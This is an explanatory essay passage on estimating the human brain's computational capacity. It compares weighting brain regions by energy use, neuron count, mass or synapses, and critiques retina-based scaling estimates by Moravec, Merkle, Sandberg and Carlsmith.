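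Levy and Calvert's analysis also gives some support to the premise that evolution has made the brain efficient. Their measure of information per joule peaks when about 2,000 synaptic transmissions go into each spike, close to the 2,500 they get by another method. This evidence covers only one type of cell and one definition of computation. By the simplest physical comparison, the same cell's computation still takes 1e8 times the minimum energy per bit.

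If every brain region spent the same small fraction of its energy on computation, the fraction would cancel and wouldn't bias energy weights. The cerebellum is the most obvious possible exception, because its granule cells spend most of their energy on long axons that carry signals to Purkinje cells. Its share of the brain's energy use therefore probably overstates its share of the brain's computation.

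Weighting by energy share can also give a neuron too little credit. *Mitigating Communication Costs in Neural Networks* (2023) proposes that non-linear dendrites let a network reduce the resources it needs for communication. A neuron that does more of its work in its own dendrites would then use less energy on signals between cells, and so would receive a smaller weight. The paper cites a similar imbalance in computer chips, where adding two 32-bit numbers may take 20 femtojoules and fetching them from memory takes about 64,000 times as much. Energy use may be a better guide to a region's memory and bandwidth needs, which FLOP/s estimates leave out, than to its FLOP/s.

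### A fixed budget per neuron

Herculano-Houzel compared the brains of six species, from a mouse with 71 million neurons to a human with 86 billion. Total glucose use varied 1,264-fold, but use per neuron ranged only from 4.9 to 7.1 femtomoles a minute, averaging 5.8, and showed no consistent trend with brain size. This near-constancy seems to favour weighting by neuron count, though it is easy to read too much into it.

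PET measurements show that the cerebellum consumes about 46 micromoles of glucose a minute. If every human neuron used the average of 5.8 femtomoles a minute, it would consume 400, about 80% of the brain's total. The average combines cortical neurons, which use about 15 femtomoles each, with cerebellar neurons, which use about 0.87. It stays constant across mammalian brains of different sizes because the ratio of cortical to cerebellar neurons is fairly stable. A typical neuron does not use 5.8 femtomoles, and hardly any neuron has the average of 1,940 synapses.

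The rat budgets give a similar gap between cortical and cerebellar cells. BioNumbers' *Specific energy usage in neocortex* lists an older estimate of 3.29e9 ATP molecules per second for signalling in a cortical neuron that fires four times a second. Howarth and colleagues' correction for spikes that use less energy lowers this by about a third, to roughly 2.2e9, or 17 times the figure for a granule cell. Herculano-Houzel's averages for cortical and cerebellar neurons also differ by a factor of 17. The agreement is more convincing because the rat budgets start from ion flows and her averages from glucose use and cell counts, although hers include upkeep as well as signalling.

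Researchers have disputed whether energy use per neuron stays constant as brains grow. Karbowski (2007), in *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences*, found that glucose use per unit of volume falls with brain volume at almost the same rate in many structures. Herculano-Houzel reports that he also estimated a rising energy cost per neuron, by assuming that neurons become sparser as brains grow. Her counts show that neurons do become sparser in larger rodent brains, but not consistently in larger primate brains. The review *Information Thermodynamics* accepts that the brain's energy cost rises linearly with its number of neurons.

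Scaling an estimate from one primate species to another gives nearly the same result whether you weight by neuron count or by energy use. A human brain has about 13 times as many neurons as a macaque's and uses about 15 times as much glucose.

### Estimates that start from energy

Energy has also served as the starting point for estimates of the whole brain. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, calculated how far nerve impulses can travel on the brain's power supply. Many axons have an insulating sheath with gaps about a millimetre apart, and an impulse jumps from gap to gap. Each jump discharges and recharges the membrane, which acts as a capacitor:

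Energy per jump = ½ × 9e-13 farads × (0.11 volts)² ≈ 5e-15 joules

Merkle put the brain's total power use at 25 watts and rounded it down to 10 for useful work, which is enough for nerve impulses to make at most 2e15 jumps per second between nodes of Ranvier. To convert jumps into synaptic operations, he estimated the distance between synapses. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, enough time for a signal to cross 100 synapses at a millisecond each while travelling about 100 millimetres. This gives one synapse per millimetre, which is about the length of one jump, so he counted each jump as one synaptic operation. Combining this with other methods, he settled on a range of 1e13 to 1e16 operations per second.

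Merkle presents 2e15 as an upper bound, which looks loose for the energy part of the calculation. In Howarth and colleagues' cortical budget, spikes use about 16% of total energy when the total includes upkeep. Sixteen per cent of 20 watts would power about 6e14 jumps per second, less than a third of Merkle's figure.

The conversion to synapses is the weaker step, because Merkle counts synapses that a signal crosses one after another, but a single impulse also reaches many synapses along the same axon at nearly the same time. On the counts used for the worked examples, a human granule cell makes about 157 synapses on Purkinje cells, or about 35 per millimetre if its axon is as long as a rat granule cell's. An energy budget for impulses therefore limits the distance they travel, and converting that distance into a limit on synaptic events requires the density of synapses along each type of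 axon.

*Energetics of the brain and AI* reports a calculation by Karlheinz Meier that estimates the energy used by spikes and synapses separately. It assumes 1e11 neurons that each fire once a second at 1e-10 joules per spike, and 1e15 synapses that each receive one signal a second at 1e-14 joules. Spikes and synapses each come to 10 watts, and the total matches the brain's 20 watts. But at the same energy per spike, the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons would use 6.9 watts on spikes alone, when the whole cerebellum uses only about 2.5 watts. Meier's energy per spike suits a cortical neuron. Applying it to every neuron is the same kind of averaging that inflates synapse counts, but the error does not show in the total.

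### Cheap to run, expensive to simulate

Carlsmith also considers energy use when judging how many FLOP/s glia and learning add to the total. He treats low energy use as some evidence that a process adds little computation, but cautions that such a process can still take a lot of computation to simulate.

Energy share can overstate or understate the computation needed to simulate a process, and both problems occur in the cerebellum. Maintaining the resting voltage takes more than half of the cerebellum's signalling energy, but in Izhikevich's model the resting voltage follows from a few constants in an equation that the computer has to evaluate anyway. A spike uses energy for every millimetre it travels along an axon, but simulating it only requires looking up where it arrives, which takes memory traffic and almost no arithmetic. By contrast, voltages in neighbouring branches of a dendrite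 influence each other as ions flow down gradients that the cell has already used energy to create. Reproducing that flow can require solving a separate equation for each branch at every time step.

A process's energy share is weak evidence, in either direction, of how many FLOPs it needs. For glia and learning, a low energy share is most persuasive alongside other reasons for a low estimate, such as how slow many of these processes are. It would be much less persuasive against a specific proposal for a complicated process that uses very little energy.

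### When the multipliers are unknown

Energy weights are most useful for extending an estimate for one large region to the whole brain, because scanners can measure regional energy use and the many granule cells don't dominate it. A Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron in the cortex needs 2.0e16 FLOP/s. If the cortex uses 78% of the brain's energy, scaling by energy gives 2.6e16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Scaling by neuron count gives 1.0e17. Summing over cell types, with Izhikevich's model for the cerebellum, gives 2.1e16, so the energy estimate is a tolerable substitute when no model of the cerebellum is available. Scaling up from the retina by energy also assumes that computation per unit of energy is equal on average across regions, but it starts from a much smaller and more specialised piece of tissue.

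Weighting individual cell types by energy share requires an energy budget like Howarth and colleagues'. Nobody has one for the human cerebellum or a detailed one for the cerebral cortex, where Howarth and colleagues say the data on different cell types are still insufficient. Once researchers know enough to build such a budget, they may also know enough to guess the FLOPs for each type directly.

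Energy use can also rule out some very high estimates. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature that is 3e-21 joules, so 20 watts could power at most about 7e21 erasures a second. (*Energetics of the brain and AI* gives 1.6e22 because it uses a limit less than half the value from the formula.) Weighting by energy is exact here, since a region's maximum erasure rate is proportional to the power it uses. The cerebellum, with 12.5% of the power, could erase at most about 8e20 bits a second.

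The estimate of 2e21 FLOP/s, which assigns the seven-layer imitation network to every neuron, passes this test for the whole brain but fails it for the cerebellum. The cerebellum's 69 billion neurons would account for 1.4e21 FLOP/s, more than its power could support even if each FLOP erased only one bit. The cortex would need 3.2e20 FLOP/s, well below its ceiling of about 5e21. Carlsmith finds limits of this kind persuasive but not conclusive, partly because a simulation may need more arithmetic than the tissue does. Still, this failure in the cerebellum is a reason to doubt that granule cells compute as much as pyramidal cells, even if we don't know what granule cells compute.

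## Scaling up from the retina: mass, neurons, synapses or energy

The retina, a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is one of the best-understood parts of the nervous system. Several estimates of the brain's computing power start with the computation needed to do the retina's job, then multiply it by how many times larger the brain is. The result depends on how one measures size, and two researchers argued in print about which measure is right.

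### A billion calculations a second

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, describes a retina of about 100 million neurons of five kinds. Light-sensitive cells pass signals through connecting cells to about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell reports on one patch of the image, signalling a difference in brightness between places (an edge) or between moments (motion). Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions to detect an edge or motion in a comparable patch of video, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second:

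1e6 ganglion cells × 100 calculations × 10 images per second = 1e9 calculations per second

Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 1e14 calculations per second, counted in computer instructions rather than FLOPs. That is about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec says is probably too few to simulate one. He was estimating what an efficient program would need to match the output of groups of about a thousand neurons.

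He used chess to check his figure for the brain. By his reckoning, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the equivalent of 3e12 instructions per second for chess, a thirtieth of that figure. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with one-thirtieth efficiency. But nobody has measured that efficiency, and a total of 1e13 instructions per second would fit just as well if the efficiency were about a third. The check is evidence only against totals below 3e12, and even those are possible if Kasparov was much better than the machine at choosing which moves to consider.

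Merkle made a similar estimate from the retina in 1989. He also assumed 100 operations per ganglion cell, but 100 times a second instead of ten, which gives 1e10 operations per second for the retina. He then scaled by neuron count. The estimates he cited for the brain ranged from 1e10 to 1e12 neurons, or 100 to 10,000 times the retina's 1e8, so his total ranged from 1e12 to 1e14 operations per second. With 86 billion neurons, the ratio is 860 and the total is 8.6e12.

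Both estimates leave out much of what the retina does. Carlsmith notes that it can also anticipate motion, signal when an expected stimulus fails to appear, adapt to different light levels and suppress vision during rapid eye movements.

### Two neural-network models

Carlsmith also considers two artificial networks that predict when ganglion cells will fire. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) fitted a three-layer convolutional network to salamander cells. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the real responses, and the cells' own variability limits this correlation to about 0.8. Batty and colleagues (2017) fitted a two-layer recurrent network to primate cells, which captured about 80% of the explainable variation.

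The convolutional network needs about 2e10 FLOP/s to predict one cell. Predicting more cells adds computation only in the last layer, so the FLOP/s per cell fall as more cells share the network. A typical experiment has about ten cells, which gives 2e9 FLOP/s per cell. Carlsmith assumes 2,500 cells, one for each pixel of the 50 × 50 input, which gives about 1e7 FLOP/s per cell and 1e13 for a million ganglion cells. With ten cells per network, the total for the retina would be 2e15.

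For the recurrent network, Carlsmith assumes that ganglion cells share no computation. The network needs about 1e5 FLOPs per ganglion cell for every 0.83 milliseconds, or roughly 1e8 FLOP/s for each cell and 1e14 FLOP/s for the retina. The first layer, which takes a patch of 31 × 31 pixels as input, accounts for about nine-tenths of this. Neighbouring ganglion cells have overlapping patches, so they could probably share some of that computation.

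Unlike Moravec's programs, which report edges and motion, the networks predict spikes. They may also use far more computation than the retina's job requires. Carlsmith compares the convolutional network, which takes in a small black-and-white image, with an image classifier that handles 224 × 224 colour images. Run ten times a second, the classifier needs about 1e10 FLOP/s, half as much as the convolutional network, and it sorts pictures into categories as well as detecting edges.

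### Factors for the whole brain

| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | Total from Moravec's 1e9 | Total from the convolutional network's 1e13 | Total from the recurrent network's 1e14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4e3 to 1e5 | 4e12 to 1e14 | 4e16 to 1e18 | 4e17 to 1e19 |
| Neurons | 1e3 to 1e4 | 1e12 to 1e13 | 1e16 to 1e17 | 1e17 to 1e18 |
| Synapses | 1e5 to 1e6 | 1e14 to 1e15 | 1e18 to 1e19 | 1e19 to 1e20 |
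| Energy use | 4e3 | 4e12 | 4e16 | 4e17 |

Switching from the smallest of Carlsmith's factors to the largest multiplies the total by 1,000, and switching from Moravec's retina estimate to the recurrent network's multiplies it by 100,000. The choice of retina estimate therefore matters more than the choice of factor, and together they spread the totals over eight orders of magnitude, from 1e12 to 1e20.

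Some of the thousandfold spread comes from uncertain counts. With 86 billion neurons and 1.67e14 synapses in the brain, and 1e8 neurons and 1e9 synapses in the retina, the factor for scaling from retina to brain is 860 by neurons and 167,000 by synapses. The synapse factor is about 194 times larger because the brain has about 1,940 synapses per neuron and the retina has ten. Changing the number of ganglion cells that share the convolutional network from 2,500 to ten changes the total by about the same factor.

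The synapse factor depends on a count of the retina's synapses that nobody has checked carefully. Sarpeshkar lists about a billion, and Carlsmith could not tell where the number came from. Sarpeshkar estimates the retina's computation at 1e10 FLOP/s or more by assuming that each synapse performs at least one multiplication 12 times a second. Scaling that figure up by synapses gives the same answer as multiplying the brain's synapse count by 12, because the retina's synapse count cancels out.

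### Moravec and Sandberg

Moravec has used more than one weight. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he recalls that in the mid-1980s he scaled by neuron count and got 1e13 calculations per second. He later switched to volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 1e14. The earlier figure implies a scaling factor of 10,000 from retina to brain, but the neuron counts in his 1998 article, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, give only 1,000.

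In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote the 2008 study of brain emulation, rejected scaling by volume. He argued that the retina has to be a flat sheet, which lengthens the distances between its cells, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute much more. He preferred to compare neuron counts, and put the brain at 1,000 to 10,000 times the retina.

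Sandberg concluded that Moravec's 1e14 might be 10 to 100 times too small. But his ratio implies that it is too large, since multiplying 1e9 by 1,000 to 10,000 gives 1e12 to 1e13. He also made a separate estimate of 1e16 events per second, which is higher than Moravec's. For that estimate, he grouped the neurons of the cortex into about 1e8 columns of 100 cells, joined by 1e14 links that each carry 100 spikes a second. He left out the cerebellum.

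Moravec replied that volume, or mass, is a far better guide to computing power than neuron count. Evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one twice as large, using the same energy and materials, so he expected brains to maximise computation per unit of volume. He added that one neuron with 10,000 synapses might match 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. He also doubted that the number of switching events measures computation well, because different circuits can achieve very different results with the same number.

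Sandberg's objection also applies to his own choice of neurons as the unit. If structural differences mean that a cubic millimetre of retina and one of cortex may do different amounts of computation, the same may be true of a neuron in each. Moravec gave a reason why his unit might stay constant across tissues, but Sandberg gave none for neurons.

### Granule cells and the trade-off

Granule cells are a good test of Moravec's argument, because the cerebellum evolved very large numbers of very small neurons. It has 69 billion neurons and weighs 154 g, which is 2.2 nanograms of tissue per neuron, including glia and axons. Cortical grey matter has 39 nanograms per neuron, about 17 times as much. Weighted by mass, the cerebellum's neurons count as only about 4 billion cortical neurons.

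Moravec's premise about the resources neurons use holds up fairly well here. On the PET rates, a neuron in cortical grey matter uses about 20 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum, close to the ratio of their masses. But using equal resources doesn't imply doing equal computation. If the cerebellum could have evolved with one cortical neuron in place of every 17 of its own, using the same resources, and didn't, the small cells were presumably better for its work. As with energy, selection equalises the survival value of the last gram of tissue, which is little guide to the value of the average gram.

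Moravec's example with synapses gives granule cells even less weight. If 50 neurons with 50 synapses each match one with 10,000, computation rises with roughly the 0.74th power of synapse count. This is between weighting all neurons equally and weighting them by synapse count. By that rule, one cortical neuron computes as much as about 300 granule cells with four synapses each, so all 69 billion granule cells would equal only 230 million cortical neurons. He offered the example in passing, and it is weak evidence. Still, the two versions of his argument give weights that differ by a factor of 17 for granule cells, the brain's most common neurons.

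The weights are easier to judge by how much computation each one gives to individual cells. The table below scales up Moravec's 1e9 using the counts, masses and energy shares given earlier for each region.

| Weight | Total for the brain | Per cerebellar neuron | Per cortical neuron | Cerebellum's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 8.6e11 | 10 | 10 | 80% |
| Mass, with a 0.4 g retina | 3.8e12 | 6 | 190 | 10% |
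| Energy | 4e12 | 7 | 190 | 12.5% |
| Mass, with a 0.02 g retina | 7.5e13 | 110 | 3,800 | 10% |
| Synapses | 1.67e14 | 160 | 9,200 | 6.6% |

Except for the shares, the last three columns are averages in calculations per second. Ten calculations per second is reasonable for a granule cell with four inputs, but very low for a cortical neuron that may receive thousands of spikes per second. Retinal neurons average only about ten synapses each, so scaling up from the retina by neuron count makes the brain's total too low, as does scaling up from Kurzweil's patch of cerebellum.

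### What the retina weighs

The mass factor ranges from 4,000 to 100,000 because published weights of the retina differ by a factor of 20. Sarpeshkar gets 0.4 g from an area of 2,500 square millimetres and an average thickness of 0.16 millimetres. Moravec uses 0.02 g, which makes the brain 75,000 times as heavy as the retina, and he rounds this up to 100,000. Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon* quotes him as calling 0.02 g the weight of the retina's processing circuitry, so he may have left out the light-sensitive cells.

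Moravec's article gives the retina an area of less than one square centimetre and a thickness of half a millimetre. *Photoreceptor Sensory Cilium*, a review of the light-sensitive cells, gives about the same thickness. The areas are harder to reconcile, but the retina has to fit inside the eye. A human eyeball is about 24 millimetres across, so its whole surface is about 1,800 square millimetres, which is less than Sarpeshkar's area for the retina alone. If the retina lines two-thirds of the eye, its area is about 1,200 square millimetres. At a thickness of 0.16 to 0.5 millimetres, it would weigh 0.2 to 0.6 g, and the brain would be about 2,500 to 7,500 times as heavy.

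By this check, 0.4 g is a reasonable mass for the retina, even though the area used to calculate it is too large. Circuitry spread over 1,200 square millimetres would have to be only 17 micrometres thick, the width of two or three small cell bodies, to weigh 0.02 g. Moravec's 1e14 is therefore probably too high for a volume-based estimate. Using his own 1e9 for the retina and a retinal mass of 0.4 g, the estimate for the whole brain is about 4e12, below the 1e13 he got by scaling by neuron count.

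The correction also weakens his reason for preferring mass. A 0.4 g retina has 4 nanograms of tissue per neuron, well below the brain's average of 17.5 but nearly twice the cerebellum's figure. Retinal neurons are small compared with cortical neurons, but not compared with the cerebellum's granule cells.

Scaling by mass counts the brain's wiring as if it computed, even if the mass is measured well. Cerebral white matter is 40% of the brain's mass, and leaving it out lowers the scaling factor for a 0.4 g retina from about 3,800 to 2,300. *What is the Computational Capacity of the Brain?* repeats the factor of 1e5 and reaches 1e14 FLOP/s, but it describes the brain only as "larger" than the retina, without stating which weight the factor uses or how uncertain it is.

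### Whether to count the light detectors

A human retina has about 100 million rods, which work in dim light, and 3 million cones, according to *Mitochondrial Retinopathies*. These light-sensitive cells make up most of its neurons. Carlsmith puts the others in the tens of millions. If there are 20 million, leaving out rods and cones raises the neuron factor from 860 to 4,300. The neuroscientist Stephen Baccus suggested to Carlsmith counting the cones, about 5 million by his figure, but not the rods when the light is bright.

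There is a good reason to leave all the rods and cones out of Moravec's estimate. His 100 instructions start from a video image, so a camera has already done the work of those cells, and the instructions correspond only to the circuitry behind them. The same reasoning applies to both neural networks, which also start from images. Any weight should be measured on the part of the retina whose work the program does, but the published factors mix the whole retina with parts of it.

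The energy factor has the same problem. If the brain uses 20 watts, a factor of 4,000 implies that the retina uses about 5 milliwatts. Sarpeshkar estimates that the rods alone use 2.1 milliwatts in the dark, when they use the most energy even though there is the least to see. Leaving them out would raise the factor to about 7,000. His calculation multiplies energy use per gram by the weight of the tissue, so it isn't independent evidence for the mass factor. If the retina were a twentieth as heavy, the energy factor would be about 80,000.

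### How the cortex differs

Better measurements would reduce the uncertainty in the scaling factors, but they wouldn't show that cortical tissue computes like retinal tissue. The retina has a narrow function that engineers can describe, which is why a program can replace a patch of it with 100 instructions. Nobody can yet describe the function of most cortical circuits that precisely, so nobody knows whether similarly short programs could replace them.

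Retinal and cortical circuits also differ, and Baccus told Carlsmith that recurrence might be the trickiest difference. Signals in the retina mostly flow one way, from the light-sensitive cells to the ganglion cells, whereas cortical neurons feed signals back to each other through far more connections. Some forms of dendritic computation occur in the retina, but much of the evidence for large effects comes from a part of the pyramidal cell's dendrites that retinal neurons don't have. If cortical dendrites multiply the computation per synapse, scaling up from the retina will leave out that extra computation, whichever weight the estimator uses.

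Moravec argued that the retina may be unusually dense in computation, because vision matters so much and the tissue must be thin enough for light to pass through. This could make estimates scaled up from it too high. He also argued the opposite, that the rest of the brain may have evolved better designs because it is free of this constraint. Markus Meister told Carlsmith that the retina is not particularly simple compared with other circuits, since it probably has about a hundred cell types and uses almost every known neurotransmitter. Other retina researchers were also fairly sympathetic to scaling up from it, though they are experts on the retina, not on the rest of the brain.

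Carlsmith treats the totals of 1e16 to 1e20 from the neural networks as weak evidence that the brain needs more than his preferred range of 1e13 to 1e17. He is unsure how the networks would scale even to one whole retina, and suspects that they use more FLOP/s than the retina's task requires. But he also thinks the totals could be too low, particularly because of learning. The retina probably changes much less with experience than the cortex does, though the neuroscientist E.J. Chichilnisky told him that this is likely a difference of degree. Neither network includes learning, so scaling them up by synapse count would leave out the computation that changes the weights of the cortex's synapses.
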